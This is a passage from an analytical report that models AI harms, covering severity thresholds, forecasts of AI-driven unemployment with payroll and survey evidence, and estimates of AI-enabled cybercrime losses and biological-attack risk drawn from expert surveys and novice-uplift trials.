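| LEAP harm event | $100 billion | 50 deaths | $2 billion |
| California SB 53 | $1 billion | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $20 million |
| Delphi "catastrophic" level | $100 billion | 1 million deaths | $100,000 |

None of these was meant as an exchange rate. Each threshold counts an event that causes either enough casualties or enough financial damage, and round numbers are convenient. SB 53's figure also isn't strictly a price per death, because it includes serious injuries.

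Still, the highest ratio is 20,000 times the lowest, and a threshold can rank harms in ways that the people who set it might not defend. LEAP's question counts an accident that kills 50 people, a loss of $500 million at $10 million per life, but not a cyberattack that costs $99 billion and kills nobody. The Delphi scale instead gives more weight to financial losses. A disaster that kills 900,000 people and damages little property is only "severe", although the deaths are a loss of $9 trillion at the same price per life, while a financial loss just over $100 billion is "catastrophic". Two people who rate these events differently may just be using different scales.

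### An interview that separates values from forecasts

An interviewer can put the questions below separately to two people who disagree. The forecasting questions come first because thinking about priorities can change people's forecasts. In a study by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5% among people taught to multiply probability by severity and 12% among people with no training. The probability they required for top priority was nearly the same in both groups.

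1. "What is the chance that AI causes each of these outcomes before the end of 2050?" The interviewer reads out precise definitions, including one for extinction.
2. "Now suppose each outcome will certainly happen unless you prevent it, and you can prevent only one. Which do you choose?"
3. "One AI accident will kill 1,000 people. Another will put some number of people out of work for five years. How large must that number be before you can't decide which to prevent?" The interviewer starts low with one person and high with the other, then repeats the question from the opposite end.
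4. "What if the first accident will kill 100,000?" If the answer to question 3 hardly changes, it is not a reliable exchange rate.
5. "One catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and the survivors certainly rebuild. Another kills everyone. How many times worse is the second?" The interviewer then asks separately how likely rebuilding really is.
6. "You can prevent 1,000 deaths this year or a larger number in 100 years. Both are certain otherwise. How large must the later number be?"
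7. "Suppose you accepted the other person's answers to question 1. What would you still disagree about?"

Answers to questions 1 and 5 can then be used to calculate expected harm. Suppose Ana gives extinction a 1% chance and considers it as bad as 82 billion deaths, because of the lost future. Ben gives it a 0.1% chance and considers it as bad as 8.2 billion deaths. Ana's expected harm is 820 million deaths and Ben's is 8.2 million, a hundredfold gap. If Ana adopts Ben's forecast, her figure falls to 82 million and a tenfold gap remains. On a logarithmic scale, their forecasts and their views of how bad extinction would be each account for half of the original gap.

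## Estimates of job losses from AI

Job losses are easier to observe than most other harms from AI because payroll records and government surveys track employment every month. But forecasts of AI's effect on US unemployment range from no noticeable change to an increase of more than 15 percentage points.

### The rival forecasts

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. He gave no probability, so his warning doesn't strictly conflict with a forecast that mass unemployment is unlikely. Critics call such warnings hype, and Amodei replies that skeptics should ask what happens if the warnings are right.

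Amodei has restated the warning several times. His January 2026 essay again warned of the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which moved the forecast's latest date to January 2031 (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 he sounded more hopeful and suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026). In June he was gloomier again, writing that significant, enduring job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" (Business Today, 2026).

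Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not significantly affected the US labor market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and he didn't expect AI to raise it noticeably over the next year. He and Amodei could both be right, since Amodei was describing a danger over several years.

Most economists expect AI to have modest effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). Yet the median respondent in every group expected labor force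 participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall only slightly, about as much as an aging population would cause anyway.

The economists forecast a larger drop in labor force participation if AI progresses rapidly. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports their forecasts that participation will fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.2% in 2050 with slow progress, or to 55.0% with rapid progress. The 4.2-point difference between the two scenarios equals about 11 million people at today's adult population of roughly 272 million.

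The economists were also very uncertain about 2030. Assuming rapid AI progress, their forecasts for the labor force participation rate ranged from 54.7% at the 10th percentile to 62.3% at the 90th. At the low end, about 21 million fewer Americans would be working or looking for work than at the 2025 rate. The 10–20% unemployment Amodei warned of would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more unemployed people than now. The economists therefore consider disruption on that scale possible, but much less likely than his warning suggests.

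### From exposed jobs to unemployed people

A Carnegie Endowment paper on the debate attributes the diverging forecasts to several unknowns, including how fast AI improves, how fast companies adopt it, how well it substitutes for workers, and how well workers adapt. The podcast study likewise found that arguments over jobs turn mostly on forecasts and causal beliefs. A simple calculation shows how these beliefs combine:

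jobs lost = exposed jobs × share at employers that adopt AI × share displaced given adoption

extra unemployed people = jobs lost per year, after new hiring × average years out of work

A job is exposed if AI could do or speed up much of the work. Many exposed jobs will survive, and some will multiply if AI makes the people in them more useful.

Suppose 20 million jobs are exposed to AI in a labor force of 170 million, and half of them disappear evenly over five years, or 2 million a year. If each displaced worker takes six months to find another job, about 1 million of them are unemployed at any moment. That raises the unemployment rate by about 0.6 percentage points, and the effect disappears six months after the losses stop. If none of them finds work, unemployment from these losses reaches 10 million at the end of the five years, which adds 5.9 points to the rate.

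The next table starts from 4.0% unemployment and shows how much depends on what happens to the same 10 million people.

| What happens to displaced workers | Change in unemployment after five years | Change in participation |
|---|---|---|
| Each finds a job after six months | +0.6 points | None |
| Each finds a job after two years | +2.4 points | None |
| None finds a job, and all keep looking | +5.9 points | None |
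| None finds a job, and all stop looking | +0.25 points | −3.7 points |

People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If 10 million people lost their jobs to AI and all gave up looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise less than if they had all searched and found new jobs within six months.

The rise in unemployment also depends on how quickly jobs disappear. If the 10 million jobs vanished in one year instead of five, and each worker still needed six months to find another, unemployment would peak 2.9 points higher. Amodei's "one to five years" therefore covers a nearly fivefold range of increases in unemployment for the same number of lost jobs.

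The two parts of his warning also don't have to come true together. In the example, half of the exposed jobs could disappear by 2030 while unemployment stayed below 5%. Even if none of the laid-off workers found another job, unemployment would reach only 9.9%, just below the bottom of his range. Reaching 20% would take about 27 million more unemployed people, more than the total number of exposed jobs in the example. Someone who expects 20% must think AI will displace many people outside entry-level office work, or that laid-off workers will spend so much less that other businesses cut jobs too.

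Here is how two people could agree about exposure and still differ eightyfold on unemployment.

| Part of the estimate | Ana | Ben | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 20 million | 20 million | 1 | 0% |
| Share at employers that adopt AI within five years | 100% | 50% | 2 | 16% |
| Share of those jobs displaced | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 21% |
| Share of displaced jobs that new hiring doesn't replace | 100% | 50% | 2 | 16% |
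| Time out of work | 2 years | 3 months | 8 | 47% |
| Rise in unemployment | 2.4 points | 0.03 points | 80 | 100% |

Nearly half of the gap between estimates comes from disagreement about how long people will stay out of work, which a better forecast of AI's abilities would not settle. Edwards, an economist Platformer interviewed, thinks predictions of mass job loss underestimate American workers by assuming that people who lose a job will never work again. But Edwards thinks the United States is badly unprepared for mass unemployment and should start planning for it.

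New hiring depends on how much more people buy when AI makes something cheaper. Amodei's hopeful scenario relies on the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total demand for it. But if each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy three times as much, 70% of the jobs disappear. Tenfold growth in demand is much easier to imagine for software than for tax returns.

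Employers can also eliminate jobs without laying anyone off. If 15% of the people in the 20 million exposed jobs quit or retire in a year, 3 million positions open up. Employers can cut 2 million jobs by filling only 1 million of those openings. Layoffs would not rise, and most of the harm would fall on people looking for their first job.

### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study that first appeared in August 2025, provides the most detailed evidence of such a squeeze. The researchers use records from the payroll company ADP to follow full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. They divide occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation.

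The sample showed no sign of economy-wide job loss. Total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and it grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

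The 19% compares employment in more and less exposed occupations, and is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The 11% decline in more exposed occupations makes up more than half of the 21-point difference, and growth in less exposed occupations makes up the rest. The comparison may also count some people twice, because a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer but now works in a hospital lowers one group's employment and raises the other's. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, although employment in every older age group grew.

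Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers in these occupations became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, whereas layoffs would have made departures more common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where AI mostly automates tasks from those where it mostly helps people do them. Only automating use was associated with a fall in young people's employment. Among workers over 40, assisting use was associated with slightly higher employment.

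This pattern would be expected if AI were replacing beginners, but the researchers call their results descriptive and caution against treating them as an estimate of AI's effect. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and part of the later fall reversed that boom. Compared with the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The reversal explains the first 13 points of that fall, but not the remaining 17.

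Education is a more serious rival explanation. Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, so anything else that hurts young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it shrank from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment may go too far, because AI is especially strong in the kind of knowledge people learn in college. The true effect could lie between the adjusted and unadjusted figures, or outside that range if there is some other cause.

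The evidence for other explanations is weaker. The gap hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations or adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. It also remained after adjustments for remote work, though Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work explained much of the link between AI exposure and employment.

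### National surveys

The Stanford sample, drawn from ADP's customers, overrepresents large firms and people in occupations exposed to AI, and it follows only firms that existed in 2021 and survived. If new small businesses are hiring the beginners that large firms turn away, the payroll figures overstate the job losses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In the ADP sample, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the government survey, the relative change was −2.2 points, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. This sixfold difference is the best reason to doubt that the national decline is close to 19%. The comparison ends in 2024, so it can't show whether the national gap has grown since.

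The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks a broader measure, the distribution of workers across occupations. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) describes the lab's first report, in which researchers found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The distribution had changed about as fast as it did after the arrival of the personal computer and the early internet.

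Yale's updates have reached much the same conclusion. In one, the researchers found that change was somewhat sharper in the months after AI's launch than with the earlier technologies, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in the October 14, 2026 update, they found no connection between their measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment.

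The occupational mix is good at detecting the decline of whole occupations, but it can miss other job losses. It wouldn't change if employers replaced young accountants with the same number of experienced ones, or if every occupation shrank by 5%.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study the people who seem most at risk. They compared recent graduates' unemployment rate in June, July and August 2026 with the rate in earlier summers and found no spike. The rate also didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people who hadn't been to college. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

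Their study is the strongest evidence against a large national crisis for graduates. It does not rule out a smaller problem, because the monthly survey includes few people of any given age and occupation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy for such groups. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but works in a coffee shop also counts as employed.

### How these findings fit together

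The Stanford researchers count jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count people without work. Young people who can't get one kind of job often take another, so employment in an occupation can fall a lot while the number of young people without work barely changes.

The decline is also small compared with the whole economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs is therefore at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. It would hardly affect Yale's measure of the occupational mix, and growth elsewhere could easily offset it in total employment.

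McCrory's strongest evidence is that unemployment had not risen among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, compared with workers in less exposed jobs. But the government classifies unemployed people by their last job, so this comparison leaves out young graduates who have never been hired. McCrory also notes that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has softened. Layoffs may be starting to matter in some places, too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and others of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California.

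The findings are compatible with a real but limited effect so far, mostly on beginners at larger firms. They don't support the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, and they provide little evidence about 2030. In the worked example, Ana's and Ben's forecasts could look almost the same in the first year or two, when few employers have adopted AI and most displaced workers have only just started looking for work.

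### What would show who is right

According to the Brookings article on the first Yale report, the researchers would expect fewer people to be working in the occupations at greatest risk if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. McCrory thinks an important reason for calm is that there is no occupation in which Claude handles all the tasks. He accepts that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation itself.

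For Amodei's original warning to come true on time, unemployment would have to rise from 4% to 10% by May 2030, or about 1.7 points a year from now on. If it were still 4% at the end of 2028, it would have to rise six points in about 17 months, faster than it did in the recession of 2007 to 2009. A slower rise would count against the timetable, but it would not refute the idea that AI will eventually replace most labor.

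Official statistics would show different kinds of job loss in different places.

| If AI has this effect | Statistics that should change first |
|---|---|
| Employers hire fewer beginners | Hiring rates, and young people's employment by occupation |
| Experienced workers lose jobs but soon find others | Layoff rates |
| Displaced workers can't find jobs | The unemployment rate, and the average time out of work |
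| Displaced workers give up looking | Labor force participation at ages 25 to 54 |
| People take worse jobs | Wages, and the number of part-time workers who want full-time work |

Anthropic (2026) uses unemployment as the main trigger in a policy framework published in June, with tiers at about 5%, about 10%, and unprecedented levels. Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is familiar and regularly measured, but recommends also watching labor force participation, underemployment, wages, and labor's share of national income. The framework also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for human work. In the calculation above, the temporary shock corresponds to a rise of 0.6 points and the lasting fall to a rise of 5.9 points.

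One statistic isn't enough to measure job losses, as the jobs report for November 2026 shows. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4%, because about 178,000 people left the labor force that month. The labor force had shrunk by 1 million over the year, and if those people had stayed and looked for work without success, the rate would have been about 4.6%. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job seems to have one.

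Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labor force, so participation at ages 25 to 54 is more informative than the total. McCrory pointed out in July that employment at those ages was close to its highest level in decades, so there was little sign then that AI had driven many people in mid-career to give up looking for work. Even a good statistic could lose its meaning if the nature of work changes. One forecaster on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* suggests that activities that now look more like leisure may someday count as work in government statistics.

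The hardest question will be whether AI caused any change in employment. McCrory's forecast covers only unemployment caused by AI, so a recession in 2027 wouldn't prove him wrong. Comparing occupations would help. Higher interest rates tend to hurt construction, where exposure to AI is low, so if office jobs disappeared while builders kept hiring, AI would be a more likely cause. But AI also creates some of the jobs in less exposed occupations. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, and similar gains in less exposed occupations would widen the gap in job growth between them and office work even if no office worker lost a job.

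## Estimates of damage from AI-enabled cybercrime and biological attack

Every year the FBI adds up the cybercrime losses reported to it, so forecasters can soon check their predictions of the total. Human-caused epidemics are too rare to provide comparable yearly figures, so estimates of deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks depend mostly on judgment. Analysts can still use the same simple model for both harms.

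### Four factors

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their estimates of AI-enabled cybercrime from four factors: how many criminals there are, how many people each one contacts, how often an attempt succeeds and how much each victim loses. AI could raise all four by enabling criminals who lacked the skills, letting each of them contact more people, making their messages more convincing and helping them pick richer victims.

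Suppose that without AI, 1,000 criminal groups each attempt a certain fraud 10 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly loss is $100 million. Ana and Ben disagree about what happens once all the groups use AI.

| Factor | Without AI | Ana | Ben | Ana ÷ Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1.7 |
| Attempts per group | 10 | 30 | 15 | 2 |
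| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $750,000 | $500,000 | 1.5 |
| Yearly loss | $100 million | $1.8 billion | $198 million | 9.1 |

Ana and Ben differ at most twofold on each factor, yet Ana expects nine times the loss that Ben does. They differ 17-fold on the harm that AI adds. After subtracting the $100 million that the groups would have stolen without AI, Ana's figure is $1.7 billion and Ben's is $98 million.

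Multiplying averages like this assumes that the factors are unrelated. Suppose half the groups succeed 3% of the time and take $900,000 each time, while the other half succeed 1% of the time and take $100,000. The averages are still 2% and $500,000, which suggests a loss of $10,000 per attempt, but the true figure is $14,000 because the groups that succeed most often also take the most. The estimate can also be too high if banks become more careful as attempts increase, because each attempt is then less likely to succeed.

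### Reported losses and forecasts for 2031

People reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up 85% of the total. Reported losses have grown by about 27% a year since 2022, when they were $10.3 billion.

In mid-2026, members of the LEAP panel forecast the FBI's figure for later years, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress through 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts.

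| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 1.24 |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 1.43 |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.52 |

Experts gave a one-in-four chance that reported cybercrime losses will reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. If losses kept growing at their recent pace, they would reach about $86 billion by then. The median forecast implies that losses will grow 22% a year with rapid AI progress and 14% with slow progress, both slower than the recent pace. Experts who forecast higher losses argued that AI favors attackers because old computer systems and human behavior will stay easy to exploit.

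The 52% gap between the two worlds in 2031 leaves out some of the harm from AI, because criminals in the slow world can also use capable AI assistants. AI progress may not cause all of the gap, either. The forecasts for 2026 already differ by $6 billion, although more than a third of that year had passed when the experts made them. Some experts probably treated rapid progress by 2030 as evidence of how good criminals' tools already were.

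### Losses that nobody reports

Many victims never contact the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the total reported to the FBI.

If better publicity raised that share to 20%, the FBI's total would rise by 42% without any additional crime. That increase is nearly as large as the gap between the 2031 forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. A forecaster can therefore be right about crime and wrong about the FBI's total, or the reverse. Two people who agree on the FBI's total may also differ sevenfold in their estimates of the actual damage.

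### AI's share of the damage

The FBI's report on 2025 was the first to count losses linked to AI. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. The Consumer Federation estimates losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which is also 4.3% of its larger total. This estimate seems to be the FBI's figure scaled up for under-reporting, so it provides no independent check on AI's share.

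The true share could be far higher, because a victim who can't tell that a language model wrote a message has no reason to mention AI. But the FBI's count probably also includes losses that AI didn't cause, since some of the same criminals would have fooled the same victims without it. A causal measure leaves those losses out:

AI's share = 1 − (loss without AI ÷ loss with AI)

In the example, this comes to 94% for Ana and 49% for Ben. But every group uses AI in both forecasts, so a perfect count of crimes that involve AI would give 100% for each. Better complaint forms could make the count more accurate, but we still wouldn't know how much the groups would have stolen without AI.

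### From benchmark scores to losses

Analysts have to model the loss that would occur without AI, because nobody can observe it. Tests of what AI systems can do are a natural starting point, but *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to particular real-world threats. It proposes asking experts to make that link.

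Murray's team, which includes researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI and several other organizations, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The team first estimated the four factors without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems with given scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. Because the experts gave ranges, the team used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew one value from each range and multiplied the values to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

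Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one kind of attack in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other kinds, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time raised expected losses. Systems that could reliably complete every benchmark task would raise them much further. No single factor accounted for the increase across all the models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree.

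The human experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success. Unlike a probability, those three quantities have no upper limit, which is also true of the dollar awards that jurors found hard to agree on. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so their estimates were least consistent for the most capable AI systems.

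The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates for the other factors were often lower and had narrower ranges. If the human experts are right, the models that rely on simulated answers underestimate both the losses and the uncertainty.

Experiments can replace some of these judgments. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 157 people, half of whom could use AI, attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion rates by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but most effects in the trial were not statistically significant.

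In the trial, AI helped novices most at the start of an attack, perhaps by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue. If that also happens outside the trial, AI may increase the number of attackers more than each attacker's chance of success. The trial may understate what AI can do for criminals now. Half of the people with AI access ran into refusals, which criminals with unrestricted models would avoid, and companies have since released much stronger models.

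### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Even decades of history would provide little evidence about the yearly risk of biological attack. If the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people were 0.3% a year, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be 86%. If the yearly chance were 1.5%, it would be 47%. Fifty years without such an epidemic would therefore favor the lower figure by less than 2 to 1.

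Both figures come from experts surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of such an epidemic in 2028, first without any assumptions about AI and then assuming that AI had particular abilities. The table gives the experts' medians.

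| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop people from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Superforecasters gave similar answers to the questions about AI's abilities.

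If the annual probability of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, expected deaths increase by at least 1,200 a year. If such epidemics killed 10 million people on average, the increase would be 120,000 a year.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists made after o3's result. The group's median forecast was still 0.3%, not 1.5%, for a similar outcome: a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

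The earlier answers implied that o3's result would raise estimates fivefold, but it does not seem to have done so, though the comparison is rough because the panels differed. Perhaps the experts had assumed that an AI system able to pass the test would also be much more useful in a laboratory. The forecasts behind Parry and colleagues' median also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

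### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct evidence, from a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. Of the participants, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models had their safety filters turned off.

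Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless. Researchers would need roughly 860 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

People with AI did get further on most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI could therefore have done anything from lowering people's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

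AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also said that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, a more worrying conclusion than Active Site's.

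One explanation for the weaker laboratory results is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer another explanation, that many novices did not use a workable plan. With colleagues at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and at RAND, they reread the Active Site participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had planned the task correctly and only 12 of them (21%) had carried it out. The new analysis found that only 29 had used a workable plan, so up to 41% of those with a chance of succeeding did.

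The AI models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the finding weakens the case that a lack of practical skill will keep novices from succeeding as AI improves. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected slow change, predicting that 7% of people with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

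The trial covers only one way that AI could raise the risk. METR (2026) notes that it would be much harder to test whether AI helps teams of experts create new weapons, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define. Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Companies released four new frontier models during this one.

### From a trial to a death toll

Forecasters had expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, five times the actual share. Yet when 65 of them forecast the risk of an outbreak again after learning the results, 30 kept the same forecast, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people succeed with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast was then 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeed with AI, so a fivefold increase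 in success roughly doubled the estimated risk.

The risk changes less than the success rate because success in a laboratory is only one part of an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the other parts for attacks by individuals or very small groups. The main scenario assumes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and helps with planning attacks.

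In that scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, partly because the newly capable people are less likely in the model to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Estimated deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% interval from about 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 8,000, with a similarly wide interval.

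Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths a year is the median of many simulations, but expected harm depends on the mean, which the highest results pull up. If the logarithms of the results roughly follow a bell curve, the mean is about 60,000 to 80,000 deaths a year. People who use the same simulations can therefore report figures that differ four- or fivefold, depending on whether they use the median or the mean.

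Suppose Ana and Ben both accept Righetti's estimate of how many people could carry out an attack without AI, and conclude from the laboratory trial that AI multiplies this number by 1.4.

| Part of the estimate | Ana | Ben | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack without AI | 89,000 | 89,000 | 1 |
| Increase due to AI | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1 |
| Share who try each year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50 million | 5 |
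| Chance that an attempt causes an epidemic | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 5 million | 500,000 | 10 |
| Expected deaths per year | 18,700 | 125 | 150 |

Suppose a larger trial shows that the increase is 2.6 times. Both estimates rise by 86%, so Ana's is still 150 times Ben's, and the difference between them grows from about 18,600 deaths a year to 34,500. A trial can bring two people's estimates closer only if they had expected different results, and even then it affects only the part of the estimate that it measures.

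Using the 1.4 in this way also requires judging how closely the study resembles a real attack. Active Site gave participants a laboratory, materials and eight weeks, and let them do the tasks separately. Someone planning an attack would have to find the materials, connect all the steps and avoid the police, but might also have more time.

### What data can narrow

| Factor | Cybercrime | Biological attack |
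|---|---|---|
| Attackers and attempts | Police and company records reveal many of them, though not all | Very few past cases, so mostly judgment |
| Chance of success | Incident records and trials | Trials of separate steps; judgment about a whole attack |
| Damage per success | Reported losses and surveys of victims | Natural epidemics give a rough guide; judgment about a new one |
| AI's effect | Trials measure added skill; judgment about what criminals would have done without AI | Trials measure added skill; judgment about who would use it |

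For cybercrime, the most useful new data would probably come from regular surveys that ask a random sample of households what they lost and whether they reported it. These surveys would separate growth in crime from growth in reporting. The FBI's total for 2026 will be an early check on the LEAP forecasts of $25 billion and $31 billion, though even an accurate total would leave AI's share uncertain.

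For biological attack, repeating the laboratory trial with current models and more people would narrow the estimate of how much AI helps novices. The current 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, a factor of 3.5. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million, a factor of 100, and a trial of novices cannot narrow that range. Research on how natural outbreaks spread and how quickly health authorities can contain them would help more. How many people would want to start an epidemic is harder to study, because those who do have strong reasons to hide it.

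## How severity estimates change policy priorities

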